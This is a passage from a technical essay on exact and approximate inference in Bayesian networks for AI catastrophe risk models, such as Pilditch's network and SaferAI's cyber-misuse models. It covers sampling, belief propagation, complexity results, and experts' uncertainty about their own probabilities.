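In the last row, the sampling probability equals the probability of a copy given the alert, so all samples have essentially the same weight and one sample is enough. In general, the best distribution to sample from is the one conditional on the evidence, but a modeller who could compute that distribution would not need to sample.

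The logical rules in Pilditch's network allow a catastrophe only if the build is feasible, the design is viable and the system is susceptible. A sampling program can therefore fix all three as true and multiply its result by their joint probability, 0.65 × 0.65 × 0.2 = 0.0845. A catastrophe then occurs in 18.7% of samples, and estimating P(AIX) to within 10% takes about 440 samples instead of 6,200.

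### Learning where to sample

Adaptive importance sampling learns a good sampling distribution as it runs. *AIS-BN* (Cheng and Druzdzel, 2011) describes a version first published in 2000. For each variable that affects the evidence, the algorithm keeps a second table, the same shape as the original, for sampling only. After each batch of samples, it uses their weights to estimate what each row would be given the evidence, and moves the sampling table part of the way towards that estimate.

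The algorithm also needs a good starting point, because it cannot learn about a state it never draws. A cause with a prior of 0.0001 would appear about once in ten batches of 1,000 samples. Cheng and Druzdzel therefore raise sampling probabilities below a threshold, usually 0.04, up to that threshold. When an observation is very unlikely, they give all states of its parents equal starting probabilities.

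They tested the method on a medical network of 179 variables, using 75 cases with 15 to 35 observed findings each. The median probability of the evidence was 7 × 10⁻²⁴, so rejection sampling would almost certainly have accepted no samples. Each algorithm had 60 seconds per case on a computer of the time. The error below is the root mean square difference from the exact probabilities, averaged over the cases.

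| Algorithm | Average error |
|---|---|
| Likelihood weighting | 0.148 |
| Self-importance sampling, an older adaptive method | 0.110 |
| AIS-BN | 0.00082 |
| Forward sampling without any evidence, for comparison | 0.00057 |

AIS-BN nearly matched the accuracy of sampling without evidence. In one typical case, running likelihood weighting for ten times as long made practically no difference.

These errors are absolute, but a catastrophe model needs a small relative error. An error of 0.00082 is about 5% of Pilditch's 1.58%, but 820 times a probability of one in a million. A reviewer of the paper suggested a measure that penalises errors in very small probabilities more heavily, but Cheng and Druzdzel kept the standard one. For a rare catastrophe, they recommend a slower variant that estimates P(catastrophe and evidence) and P(evidence) in separate runs, each with its own sampling tables.

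*Confidence Inference in Bayesian Networks* shows how the errors of the two runs combine. If each estimate is within 10% of the truth, their ratio can be up to 22% too high or 18% too low. Small absolute errors give no similar guarantee, because dividing by a very small probability of the evidence can magnify them without limit.

Adaptive sampling can still miss a route to catastrophe. If the sampling tables rarely produce that route, most runs will contain no samples of it, and an occasional run will contain one with a very large weight. Modellers who know of an unlikely but dangerous route should therefore raise its sampling probability themselves.

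### Gibbs sampling and logic gates

Gibbs sampling starts from one complete scenario that agrees with the evidence, then redraws each unobserved variable in turn from its probability distribution given the current states of all the others. Only the variable's parents, its children and its children's other parents affect that distribution, so each step takes little computation. Over a long run, the share of time a variable spends in each state should approach that state's probability given the evidence.

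This works only if the algorithm can eventually reach every possible scenario, and logic gates can prevent that. In Pilditch's network, Po (the AI has enough power) is true exactly when De (a viable design) and SSu (a susceptible system) are both true. Suppose the starting scenario has a viable design, no susceptible system and no power:

- Redrawing Po leaves it false, because the system is not susceptible.
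- Redrawing SSu also leaves it false, because a viable design in a susceptible system would always have enough power.

Changing De first does not help. If De becomes false, SSu can become true, but then De cannot become true again while Po is false. The algorithm would have to change two variables in the same step to reach a scenario with power.

A Gibbs sampler that starts in a state without power therefore never samples a catastrophe and estimates its probability as 0%. One that starts in a state with power never leaves that state and estimates 12.1%, which is the probability of catastrophe given power. Neither estimate converges to the correct value of 1.58%, however long the sampler runs.

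Changing the table's probability of 1 to 0.999 lets the sampler cross between the two sets of scenarios, but it would move from a scenario without power to one with power less than once in every thousand rounds of updates. A better solution is to redraw SSu and Po together. In a larger network, modellers would have to find every group of variables that needs to be redrawn together, and some groups might be large.

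Strong dependencies slow Gibbs sampling even when no probability is exactly zero. In *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks*, Dagum and Chavez (1993) analysed a related method and linked its running time to the strength of the dependencies between variables. Cheng and Druzdzel noted in 2000 that Gibbs sampling and related methods were less common in practice than likelihood weighting, because they converge slowly and each update takes a lot of computation.

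### Loopy belief propagation

Pearl's original message-passing method is exact on networks without loops. Loopy belief propagation applies the same method to networks with loops. Each variable repeatedly sends messages to its parents and children until the messages stop changing. Each message covers only one variable, so the amount of computation in each round depends on the size of the families, not on treewidth.

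The method assumes that the messages arriving at a variable carry independent information. In a loop, the same information can arrive by two routes, and the method counts it twice or ignores the dependence between the routes. Lin, Neil and Fenton (2020) state in *Improved High Dimensional Discrete Bayesian Network Inference using Triplet Region Construction* that the method has no general guarantee of accuracy when the graph has cycles.

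Pilditch's network shows how large the error can be. Without evidence, the messages from children to parents carry no information, and the method computes each variable's probability as if its parents were independent. The messages settle within a few rounds on these values:

| Variable | Exact probability | Loopy belief propagation |
|---|---|---|
| In (incentive) | 65.8% | 68.8% |
| Bu (AGI built) | 32.2% | 34.2% |
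| AIX (catastrophe) | 1.58% | 0.60% |

The first two errors are small, but the probability of catastrophe is too low by a factor of 2.6 because the calculation counts the requirement for a viable design several times. Multiplying the experts' separate probabilities, which gives 0.54%, has the same problem.

*Loopy Belief Propagation for Approximate Inference* (Murphy, Weiss and Jordan, 2013) reports the best-known early tests of the method, from 1999. Engineers had found that it worked extremely well for decoding error-correcting codes, and Murphy and colleagues wanted to know whether it would also work on other networks. They compared its answers with exact ones on a layered network, small random networks of diseases and symptoms, and ALARM, a network for monitoring patients in intensive care. The method always converged, in an average of 9 to 15 rounds, to answers close to the exact ones.

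Loopy belief propagation failed on QMR-DT, the large network of diseases and findings. Murphy and colleagues tested it on four cases with fewer than 20 positive findings, which Quickscore could solve exactly. In all four, the estimates for nearly every disease jumped back and forth between two very different values, and the correct probability was not always between them.

Small prior probabilities were a major cause of the oscillation. Diseases in QMR-DT typically have priors of around 0.001, while those in the small test networks had priors drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The small networks rarely converged when Murphy and colleagues gave them low priors, and all four QMR-DT cases converged to accurate answers when given random priors between 0 and 1. Weak links between diseases and findings also caused oscillation.

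Simple repairs did not solve the problem. Averaging the two values gave poor results. Averaging each new message with the previous one made three of the four cases settle, but the estimates for several diseases were badly wrong.

Murphy and colleagues suggested that convergence might show whether unmodified loopy belief propagation suits a given problem. On Pilditch's network, however, the method converges and still gives the wrong probability of catastrophe. AI risk models are also likely to have the small priors that made the method fail on QMR-DT. Forward sampling is a better choice for a prior probability of this size, because 6,200 samples give a typical relative error of 10% and the modeller can measure that error.

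### Region-based methods

Region-based methods pass messages between small overlapping groups of variables, called regions, instead of between single variables. This lets them account for dependencies within each region. Each region has a counting number to avoid double counting. If the regions {A, B, C} and {B, C, D} each have counting number 1, their overlap {B, C} has counting number −1, so B and C count only once in total. The answer is exact when the regions are the groups of a junction tree. Smaller regions take less memory but lose some of the dependencies, and accuracy depends heavily on the choice of regions.

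Lin and colleagues automate this choice with a method called triplet region construction. They first add intermediate variables so that no variable in the network has more than two parents. They then build regions of three variables, using a local test to choose between triplets that could represent the same dependency. Unlike loopy belief propagation, their method always converges. However, each intermediate variable has one state for every combination of its parents' states, so a variable with many parents still requires large tables.

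Tests of the method used networks with treewidths from 2 to 33, some with tables full of probabilities close to 0 and 1. The error measure was Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. On the largest network, with 14,306 variables and a treewidth of 33, the average divergence for single variables was 0.00002 and the worst was 0.0013. On Munin, a network of 1,041 variables, the worst was 0.0038, compared with 0.15 for two older region-based methods.

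Lin and colleagues report worst cases because averages can hide large errors in a few variables. In many of their tests, the older methods made the less likely outcome appear more likely for some combinations of variables. Their own method can be slow. On a genetics network with treewidth 19, it took 372 seconds in its faster form and five hours when they kept every region needed for one of its theoretical properties.

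The divergence can be small even when the estimate for a rare event is seriously wrong. Reporting 0.60% instead of 1.58% for Pilditch's catastrophe gives a divergence of only about 0.006. Reporting one in ten million instead of one in a million gives a divergence of about 0.000001, far below the average error in these tests. The results are therefore encouraging for common events in wide networks, but they do not establish that the method is accurate for catastrophes.

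### How hard approximation is

Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximate inference is NP-hard in general. Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, explains that this applies to both absolute and relative error. Even a randomised method with a small chance of failure cannot solve the problem quickly in general, unless such methods can solve every problem in NP quickly.

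The argument that exact inference is hard also applies to approximation with bounded relative error. An estimate within 10% of the true probability is zero exactly when that probability is zero, so in a network that encodes a logical formula, it would reveal whether the formula has a solution. Dan Roth later showed that relative approximation is as hard as counting the solutions.

Without evidence, forward sampling can easily estimate a probability to within a fixed absolute error, but conditioning on evidence makes this hard. For example, a network can encode a Boolean formula with n variables, each true with probability 0.5, and an alarm that sounds if the formula is true or if a separate fault occurs, which has probability 1/4ⁿ. If the formula has no solution, the fault is certain given the alarm. If it has at least one, the formula is true with probability at least 1/2ⁿ, so the probability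 of the fault given the alarm is at most 1/2ⁿ. For a large formula, an estimate of that probability with an error of 0.4 would be enough to tell whether the formula has a solution.

Treewidth is also a general obstacle to approximate inference. Chandrasekaran and colleagues extended their theorem about exact inference to randomised approximation of the total that a junction tree computes by summing the products of table entries. For any family of graphs with growing treewidth, some tables make this total hard to approximate.

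The most probable explanation of the evidence is also hard to approximate. In *Treewidth and the Computational Complexity of MAP Approximations*, Kwisthout finds that it is intractable in general to find an explanation close to the best one, whether closeness is measured by probability, content or rank. Kwisthout also suggests that randomised methods can succeed despite a large treewidth if the best explanation has a high probability. In Pilditch's network, the scenario in which all eleven variables are true accounts for 49.5% of the probability of a catastrophe, so it would make up about half of the samples drawn given a catastrophe.

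Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, proved that inference can be approximated efficiently in networks without extreme conditional probabilities. To test for these, the modeller divides the highest probability of each state of each variable, in any row of the variable's table, by the lowest. The largest of these ratios is the local variance bound, which must not grow faster than a polynomial in the size of the network.

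Rare events can meet this condition. If an event has a probability of one in a million in some rows and two in a million in others, the ratio is only 2. The algorithm fixes the event as true and averages the probabilities in the matching rows, as likelihood weighting does for evidence, so the event does not have to occur in a sample.

Only the variables in the query and the evidence matter for this purpose, as Pradhan and Dagum point out. If there are k of them and the largest ratio is Γ, the number of samples needed is at most

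(4 × Γᵏ / r²) × ln(2/δ),

where δ is the accepted chance of failure. With a ratio of 2, an error of 10% and a 5% chance of failure, two such variables need at most about 6,000 samples. Twenty need up to 1.5 billion, so even mild differences between rows weaken the guarantee when there are many incident reports.

Pilditch's network falls outside the class covered by the positive result. The probability of catastrophe is 0.95 in one row of its table and zero in 30 others, so the ratio is infinite. The tables for misaligned goals, escape, power and a build also contain zeros. Other catastrophe networks will often have the same problem, because they describe necessary conditions, and the outcome is impossible or nearly so when any of them is missing.

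Fixing the catastrophe as true and averaging its table entries therefore reduces the number of samples needed only slightly. Estimating P(AIX) to within 10% takes about 5,500 samples this way, compared with 6,200 by simple counting. If an expert replaced the zeros in AIX's table with 0.001, the ratio would be 950 and the guarantee would apply, but its upper limit would be 1.4 million samples.

A network outside the class is not necessarily hard in practice. *Understanding the Behavior of Belief Propagation* (2022) stresses that the hardness results show only that some intractable models exist. Forward sampling can estimate the prior probability of a catastrophe unless the catastrophe is extremely rare. A query for its probability given several unlikely incidents involves the rare evidence and nearly deterministic tables that the hardness proofs use. Zeros in the tables cause trouble for sampling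 but can make exact inference easier, so an arithmetic circuit is worth trying before giving up on such a query.

### Checking an approximate answer

A modeller can check the approximate method on a version of the network small enough for the junction tree to give exact answers. Cheng and Druzdzel did this with 179 of the 422 variables in their medical network. Running both methods on the same reduced network means that any difference between their answers comes from the approximation and not from the missing variables.

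The reduced network should keep the features most likely to cause errors, including shared causes, small priors and unlikely evidence. Removing the shared cause De from Pilditch's network would make loopy belief propagation look much more accurate than it is. Good results on a small network are also weaker evidence of accuracy on the full network when the full network has many more observations.

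For weighted samples, modellers can calculate the effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

The effective sample size equals the number of samples if all the weights are the same, and falls towards 1 if a single sample dominates. In the example of the AI that may have copied itself, suppose likelihood weighting draws 10,000 samples and only one contains a copy. The effective sample size is 1.6, a sign that the result is unreliable. Importance sampling that draws a copy half the time has an effective sample size of about 7,400.

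An estimate can be wrong even when the effective sample size is high. There is a 37% chance that none of the 10,000 samples from likelihood weighting contains a copy. In that case, all the weights are equal and the effective sample size is at its maximum of 10,000, but the estimated probability of a copy is zero instead of 80%. Modellers can guard against this by repeating the run with higher sampling probabilities for the rare causes and comparing the results.

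They can also check whether the error shrinks at the expected rate, since four times as many samples should halve the spread between repeated runs. In Cheng and Druzdzel's tests, the error fell by a factor of between 1.75 and 2.25 in about 96% of the AIS-BN cases, but in only 13% of the likelihood weighting cases. Repeated Gibbs runs should start from very different scenarios, including some with a catastrophe. In Pilditch's network, this would produce conflicting answers of 0% and 12.1%, revealing that the sampler gets stuck.

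Bounds give a stronger guarantee, because the true probability must lie between them. *Bounded conditioning* (Horvitz, Suermondt and Cooper, 2022) describes a method whose bounds tighten steadily with more computation and eventually meet at the exact answer. The method fixes a few variables so that exact inference becomes feasible, then works through the combinations of their states. The probability of catastrophe found so far is a lower bound, and adding the total probability of the unexamined combinations gives an upper bound.

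For a rare catastrophe, these bounds can stay too wide to be useful until the calculation is almost finished. Suppose a modeller fixes BFe, De and SSu in Pilditch's network and works through the eight combinations of their values from most to least probable. The first four cover 80% of the probability but include no catastrophes, so the bounds on the probability of catastrophe are 0% and 20%. The fifth, in which all three variables are true, narrows the bounds to 1.6% and 13.1%. For a one-in-a-million catastrophe, the upper bound is close to the true value only once the unexamined combinations have a total probability of around a millionth or less.

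Logical rules can narrow the bounds sooner. In Pilditch's network, a catastrophe is impossible unless BFe, De and SSu are all true. A modeller can use this rule to exclude the other seven combinations immediately, and a single exact calculation then gives 1.58%.

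## Experts' uncertainty about their own probabilities

The calculations so far have treated every entry in a probability table as a known number, but experts are seldom that sure. Pilditch puts the probability that the surrounding system is susceptible (SSu) at 20%, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. Uncertainty about a probability is called second-order uncertainty. Pilditch gives the example of two panels whose forecasts both average 50%. The forecasts range from 48% to 52% on one panel and from 20% to 80% on the other, so the first average deserves much more confidence.

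Experts' uncertainty about their own probabilities adds no arrows to the diagram, so the treewidth stays the same, but this uncertainty can increase the number of times a computer has to solve the network.

### Drawing whole sets of tables

The usual calculation combines sampling with exact inference. A program draws a value for every uncertain row in the probability tables, solves the network exactly with the completed tables, and records the answer. It then repeats the process with new draws, and the recorded answers give both an average and a spread.

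Pilditch's simulation in *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration* does this 10,000 times for each year. For 2070, the five variables without parents have standard deviations of 14.16 percentage points. Most of the other judgements have standard deviations of 10 points, a few have 5, and the rows that must logically be zero have none. The average probability of catastrophe is 1.68%, with a standard deviation of 1.25 points.

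The total computation is the number of draws times the computation needed for one run of the junction tree algorithm. The times below assume a computer processes a billion table entries per second, and the last two rows count only one table.

| Network | Entries per run | Entries for 10,000 runs | Time per forecast year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilditch's network | 200 | 2 million | 0.002 seconds |
| One two-state table, width 25 | 67 million | 671 billion | 11 minutes |
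| One two-state table, width 30 | 2.1 billion | 21 trillion | 6 hours |

At width 25, a forecast for each of 80 years would take about 15 hours. Memory use does not grow with the number of runs, because the program can reuse the same space for each one. If the network is too wide for even one exact run, the program has to sample inside the network as well.

The number of draws needed depends on the spread of the answers, not on the number of uncertain rows. With Pilditch's spread, about 55 draws are enough to estimate the average with a typical error of 10%. More draws make the average more precise but do not reduce the 1.25 points, which reflect the expert's own doubt.

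### One exact run gives the mean

For a query without evidence, the average often needs no repeated runs. The probability of an event is the sum of the probabilities of all the complete scenarios in which it happens. For each scenario, the product formula multiplies one entry from each variable's table. It uses only one row of each table because the scenario fixes the states of every variable's parents.

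With all the other tables held fixed, the probability of the event is therefore linear in any one row. For a two-state variable, it has the form

P(event) = a + b × θ,

where θ is the uncertain probability in that row and a and b do not depend on it. If the tables are uncertain independently of one another, the average of each product equals the product of the averages. One exact run with every row at its mean then gives the mean answer. Rows within the same table may be correlated, because they never meet in a product.

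Suppose the probability of a viable design (De) is equally likely to be 0.50 or 0.80. The probability of catastrophe is then 1.21% or 1.94%. The average is 1.58%, which is also the result of setting De to its mean of 0.65. Using the mean also works for interventions, which only remove a table from the product.

Conditioning on evidence makes the answer a ratio of two probabilities, and the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages. Suppose an AI model has a 0.1 probability of being misaligned, and an audit raises an alarm for a misaligned model with probability 0.9. The false alarm rate is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.19. After an alarm, the probability of misalignment is 91% with the lower rate and 34% with the higher one, for an average of 63%. Running inference once with the mean rate of 0.10 gives 50%.

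The 50% answer is better than the 63%, which only repeated runs can produce. An alarm is evidence that false alarms are common, so the higher false-alarm rate deserves more weight once the alarm has sounded. Weighting each draw by the probability of the evidence under that draw, as with the experts' weights in a linear pool, lowers the average to 50%. A modeller who wants one probability to act on can therefore still use a single run, as long as the tables are independent.

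The shortcut requires the mean of an expert's distribution, which can differ from the expert's best guess. An expert might say that a probability is most likely 1% but could be anywhere from 0% to 30%. A PERT distribution, a smooth curve fitted to those three values, has a mean of (0 + 4 × 1 + 30) / 6, or 5.7%. Running the network with the best guess of 1% would understate the risk.

### Why the simulation gives 1.68% instead of 1.58%

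By this argument, Pilditch's simulation should have averaged 1.58%, the exact answer at the central values. Its average differed from that by about 0.1 points, which is too much to be explained by chance. With 10,000 draws and a standard deviation of 1.25 points, the standard error of the average is 0.0125 points, one eighth of the difference.

The likely cause is the treatment of impossible draws, those below 0 or above 1. In a normal distribution with a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.1416, 8% of draws fall below 0. Po has a mean of 1, so half its draws exceed 1. A program can move such draws to the nearest limit or discard them and draw again. Both rules change the means. The table compares their effects, assuming independent normal draws, with Pilditch's reported results.

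| Treatment of draws outside 0 to 1 | P(AIX) | Standard deviation, in points | P(Bu) | P(AIX given Bu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No draws, central values only | 1.58% | none | 32.2% | 4.90% |
| Move to the nearest limit | 1.60% | 1.36 | 32.1% | 4.99% |
| Discard and draw again | 1.70% | 1.27 | 31.7% | 5.36% |
| Pilditch's reported results | 1.68% | 1.25 | 31.55% | 5.32% |

Drawing again fits all four figures best. Pilditch does not state the rule in the post, so this is an inference from the results. Drawing again affects SSu most, raising its mean from 0.200 to 0.223, but smaller shifts in other rows partly cancel this effect.

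The extra 0.10 points therefore come from an accidental change to the expert's estimates, not from the uncertainty itself. A beta distribution avoids the problem for SSu because it stays between 0 and 1. With parameters 1.4 and 5.6, it has a mean of 0.20 and almost the same standard deviation as Pilditch's.

### What the spread is for

Some forecasters argue that the spread should change the headline estimate. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, another entry in the Future Fund's competition, Bates argues that "means are misleading" when conditional probabilities are uncertain over several orders of magnitude. Bates's best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AGI is about 1.6%, the geometric mean of simulated forecasts.

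For a bet or a decision, the arithmetic mean is the right summary. The geometric mean, like the logarithmic pool, gives too much weight to very low estimates. According to a comment on *Dissolving AI Risk*, the forum version of the essay, the essay's distribution gives a 33.2% chance that the risk is below 1% and a 7.6% chance that it is above 35%. Risks above 35% alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, to the arithmetic mean. Pilditch mentions a "very similar estimate" from another analysis of uncertainty, apparently this one, but Pilditch's 1.68% is an arithmetic mean, so the two figures are not comparable.

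The spread is more useful for deciding what to study next. In Pilditch's network, learning the true value of SSu would reduce the spread most. If SSu were fixed at its mean, the standard deviation of the answer would fall from about 1.27 points to 0.75. Pilditch also recommends further research on SSu, but on the grounds that arguments about it point in several directions.

Marx (2026) automates this kind of ranking for models of biological risk from AI. The program gives each step a distribution, samples from these distributions, and ranks the steps partly by how much knowing each step's value would be expected to improve a decision.

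### When judgements move together

The shortcut fails if uncertainty in different tables is correlated. Suppose a catastrophe needs two steps. One expert gives both a probability of 0.1, and another gives both 0.9. The average for each step is 0.5, so a run at the means gives 0.25. But the experts' own answers are 0.01 and 0.81, which average 0.41. In general,

mean of the product = product of the means + covariance,

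and the covariance here is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. With four such steps, the correct average is 0.33 and the run at the means gives 0.06.

Correlation of this kind is likely among experts on AI risk, because someone who expects rapid progress may be pessimistic about many steps at once. If one expert is a standard deviation above Pilditch on feasibility, design, susceptibility, misalignment and escape from control, and another is a standard deviation below on all five, their probabilities of catastrophe are 5.23% and 0.21%. Those probabilities average 2.72%. Averaging the two experts' table entries instead gives Pilditch's entries, and running the network with those gives 1.58%.

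In the two-level calculation, drawing correlated values takes no more computation than drawing independent ones. The simplest way is to pick one expert at a time and use all of that expert's numbers together. Alternatively, the modeller can add a variable for the shared outlook, which raises the treewidth by at most 1, as the expert variable does in a linear pool. A single exact run then gives the correct mean.

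Networks with yearly time slices have a similar problem, because they use the same uncertain table many times. Suppose two experts put the annual probability of catastrophe at 0.1% and 1.9%. At the average of 1%, the probability over 50 years is 39.5%. Calculated separately, the experts' 50-year probabilities are 4.9% and 61.7%, which average 33.3%. Here, using the average annual probability gives too high a result, because most of the second expert's risk falls in the early years and a catastrophe can happen only once.

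### Ranges without a distribution

An expert may be willing to say that a probability lies between 0.5 and 0.6, but not which values in that range are more likely. A credal network can represent this range directly. It has the same kind of diagram as a Bayesian network, but each row of its probability tables holds a closed, convex set of allowed distributions instead of a single one. For a two-state variable, that set is an interval. A query gives the lowest and highest probabilities consistent with these sets.

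*Probabilistic Inference in Credal Networks* (Mauá, de Campos and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which two variables are each true with a probability between 0.5 and 0.6. A third variable indicates whether they have the same state. The probability that they match is lowest, at 0.50, when at least one of them has probability 0.5, and highest, at 0.52, when both have probability 0.6.

This calculation assumes strong independence, which means that a single exact network underlies the ranges and the two variables are independent in it. The main alternative, epistemic irrelevance, requires only that learning one variable's state leaves the allowed range for the second unchanged. The second variable's probability may still move within that range, so the bounds on a match widen to 5/11 and 5/9, or about 45% and 56%.

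An expression that is linear in a row reaches its highest and lowest values at the ends of the row's range. Under strong independence, a program can therefore find the bounds by trying every combination of ends and solving the network exactly for each.

Of the 30 judgements in Pilditch's network, 16 affect the probability of catastrophe. Setting each of the 16 to the low or high end of its range gives 65,536 combinations. Raising any of them raises the probability of catastrophe, so only two combinations are needed to find the bounds, one with all 16 low and one with all 16 high. With ranges of one standard deviation either side, cut off at 0 and 1, the bounds are 0.09% and 9.2%.

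The upper of these bounds is about a hundred times the lower, because they allow every judgement to be wrong in the same direction at once. Random draws rarely come near such extremes, so the lowest and highest of 10,000 simulated answers can't replace the bounds. The bounds also treat the experts' ranges as hard limits, but in the IDEA protocol experts state how confident they are that the truth lies within their range, which means it may lie outside.

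### Why low treewidth no longer suffices

Trying every combination soon becomes impractical. *Inference in Polytrees with Sets of Probabilities* (2012) describes a small network with 4¹⁸ combinations, or about 69 billion. The network is a polytree, so it has no loops even ignoring the direction of the arrows. With exact probabilities, message passing would solve it quickly.

No general method avoids the search unless P equals NP. De Campos and Cozman (2005), in *The Inferential Complexity of Bayesian and Credal Networks*, showed that computing the bounds is NP-hard even on polytrees of bounded treewidth. *On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks* (Mauá, de Campos and colleagues, 2013) later proved this using variables with at most three states. The proof encodes the partition problem, the problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with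 equal sums.

The network in the proof is a chain of three-state variables that starts with probability 1/3 in each state. Each number in the list has its own two-state variable, with an arrow into one link of the chain and a range from 0 to 1. Its state decides which group the number joins. A number in the first group reduces the probability of the chain's first state, and a number in the second group reduces that of the second state. The lost probability goes to the third state, where it stays. If s is the first group's share of the total, the final probability of being in either of the first two states is

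(2⁻²ˢ + 2⁻²⁽¹⁻ˢ⁾) / 3.

This is smallest when s is one half, where it equals 1/3. For the numbers 3, 1 and 2, putting 3 in one group and 1 and 2 in the other gives 1/3, while grouping 3 with 1 gives 0.342. The lower bound is therefore 1/3 if and only if an equal split exists. The treewidth of this network is only 2, however long the list is.

The 2013 paper by Mauá and colleagues also proves that computing the bounds is NP-hard on trees, where no variable has more than one parent and the treewidth is 1. The proof uses one variable with three states and otherwise only variables with two. Every row of the table except the last assumes that no variable has many parents.

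| Shape of the network | Exact probabilities | Ranges, strong independence | Ranges, epistemic irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | easy | NP-hard | easy |
| Polytree | easy | NP-hard, but easy if every variable has two states | NP-hard |
| Any shape | #P-hard | NP^PP-hard | NP^PP-hard |

NP^PP is a class of problems that combine search with counting. For a credal network, the search is over the endpoints of the probability ranges, and testing each choice of endpoints can be as hard as ordinary inference.

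Low treewidth still helps with approximation. In *Updating Credal Networks is Approximable in Polynomial Time*, Mauá, De Campos and Zaffalon (2012) adapted a form of variable elimination into an approximation method with a guaranteed error bound. It runs in polynomial time if both the treewidth and the number of states per variable are bounded. Without the limit on states, even approximation is NP-hard at bounded treewidth, as Mauá reports in *Denis D. Mauá's PhD Thesis on Algorithms and Complexity Results*.

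Modellers can also limit which variables have ranges. According to *Propositional and Relational Bayesian Networks Associated with Imprecise and Qualitative Probabilistic Assesments* (2012), computing the bounds in a network of two-state variables is essentially no harder than ordinary inference if every part with loops has exact probabilities and the parts together form a polytree. In Pilditch's network, BFe, SSu and Op each connect to the rest by a single arrow. An expert could give ranges for those three and exact numbers for the other eight variables, and inference would still benefit from the low treewidth.

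### Damages and other continuous quantities

Some quantities in a risk model, such as the financial damage from a cyberattack, can take any value in a range. An ordinary probability table cannot represent them, because it would need an entry for every possible amount, and the table for any variable that depends on the damage would need a row for each amount.

If damage has no children and the modeller wants only its average, the junction tree can stay as it is. The tree gives the probability of each combination of values of the damage variable's parents. The modeller multiplies each probability by the mean damage for that combination and adds the results. But if other variables depend on damage, or the modeller wants the probability that damage exceeds some threshold, the modeller needs its distribution.

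The simplest solution is to divide the range into fixed intervals and treat each as a state. If damages vary over several orders of magnitude, most of the states are wasted when the intervals are equal. If total damage is the sum of direct and indirect damage, the joint table of the three variables has 8,000 entries with 20 intervals each and a million with 100 intervals each, even though the treewidth is only 2.

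In 2007, Martin Neil, Manesh Tailor and David Marquez published dynamic discretisation, a method that chooses the intervals during the calculation. It starts with a few wide intervals, fills in the tables from the formulas for the continuous variables and runs the junction tree algorithm. It then estimates the error in each interval, splits the intervals with the most error and may merge those with little. It repeats these steps until the answers settle. An R package for the company agena.ai's software lets a modeller define a variable by an expression, such as a normal distribution, instead of a table, according to its documentation on CRAN, the R package archive.

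An example shows why the choice of intervals matters. Suppose damage lies between $1 billion and $1,000 billion, and its probability density falls with the square of the amount. The true probability that it exceeds $100 billion is 0.9%. If the program treats amounts within an interval as equally likely, and at each step halves the interval with the most error, which here is always the lowest, its estimates are:

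| Intervals | Estimated probability of damage above $100 billion |
|---|---|
| 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 4 | 21% |
| 5 | 1.0% |

Equal intervals would need 16 states to reach the same answer. If a modeller cares only about the $100 billion threshold, placing a boundary there makes the estimate exact with two intervals.

Splitting an interval adds states but no arrows, so the treewidth stays the same and the program can reuse the junction tree's structure in every round. The total computation is the sum over all rounds, and the computation in each round depends on the number of states at that point. New evidence can shift the probability to a different part of the range, so the program has to choose the intervals again for each set of evidence.

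The method has two limits for catastrophe models. First, continuous variables require much larger tables at any given width. A group of six, each with 20 intervals, needs a table of 64 million entries. Second, an error measure weighted by probability can leave the intervals for very large, unlikely damages wide. In the example, the program never splits the interval from $500 billion to $1,000 billion because it contains only 0.1% of the probability, even though it contributes about a tenth of the expected damage.

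## What limits the published AI risk models

Treewidth limits a risk model only if someone can fill in its probability tables. The AI risk models published so far are small enough, or simple enough in structure, that an ordinary computer could solve them exactly. Their size depends mainly on how many judgements experts can supply. This could change as language models take over some of the experts' work and modellers link their networks together.

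### A test for any network

Modellers can check whether exact inference will work before they ask experts for any probabilities, because steps 1 to 6 below need only the diagram, the number of states of each variable and the list of intended queries.

1. For each query, delete the variables that cannot affect the answer and fix the observed ones.
2. Multiply together the numbers of states of the remaining variables. If the result is below about a billion, the full joint distribution fits in 8 GB of memory. No table in a junction tree can be larger than that, so treewidth is not a problem.
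3. Otherwise, join the parents and run the min-fill heuristic several times, breaking ties at random. Keep the elimination order whose largest table is smallest.
4. Compute a lower bound on the width from the largest family or by contracting edges. If the bound is well below the heuristic's width, search for a better order before changing the model.
5. Multiply the number of entries in the largest table by 8 bytes to get the memory it needs.
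6. Multiply the running time by the number of repeated runs, counting draws of uncertain tables, experts, forecast years and sets of evidence.
7. If the memory or time is too large, look for zeros, logic gates and noisy-OR tables that allow an exact shortcut.
8. If there are none, use an approximate method and test it on a smaller version of the network.

Suppose a network has 60 two-state variables, the min-fill heuristic finds an elimination order of width 27, and the lower bound on the treewidth is 22. The largest table has 2²⁸ entries and takes up 2.1 GB, which fits in memory. At a billion entries per second, one pass through that table takes 0.27 seconds. Repeating the pass for 10,000 draws of the uncertain probabilities takes 45 minutes, and doing so for each of 80 forecast years takes 60 hours. If a better order reaches the lower bound, the largest table shrinks by a factor of 32 and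 the total falls to about two hours. One run per year is enough if the modeller needs only the average answer to a query without evidence and the uncertainty in each table is independent of the others.

Pilditch's network, with a treewidth of 5, passes at the second step because its joint distribution has only 2,048 entries.

### SaferAI's nine cyber models

In December 2025 SaferAI published a set of networks based on many more expert judgements. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine types of attack, from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. Each model estimates annual economic damage from four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a successful attempt.

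The probability that an attack succeeds is calculated from a series of steps based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access or moving between computers inside a network. The modellers leave out a tactic if failing at it would not stop the attack. They treat each remaining tactic as a two-state variable, and the attack succeeds only if every one of these tactics does.

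In the model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, ten criminal groups each make 200 attempts a year without help from AI. About 6.4% of attempts succeed, and a success costs the victim about $0.8 million, so the expected damage is

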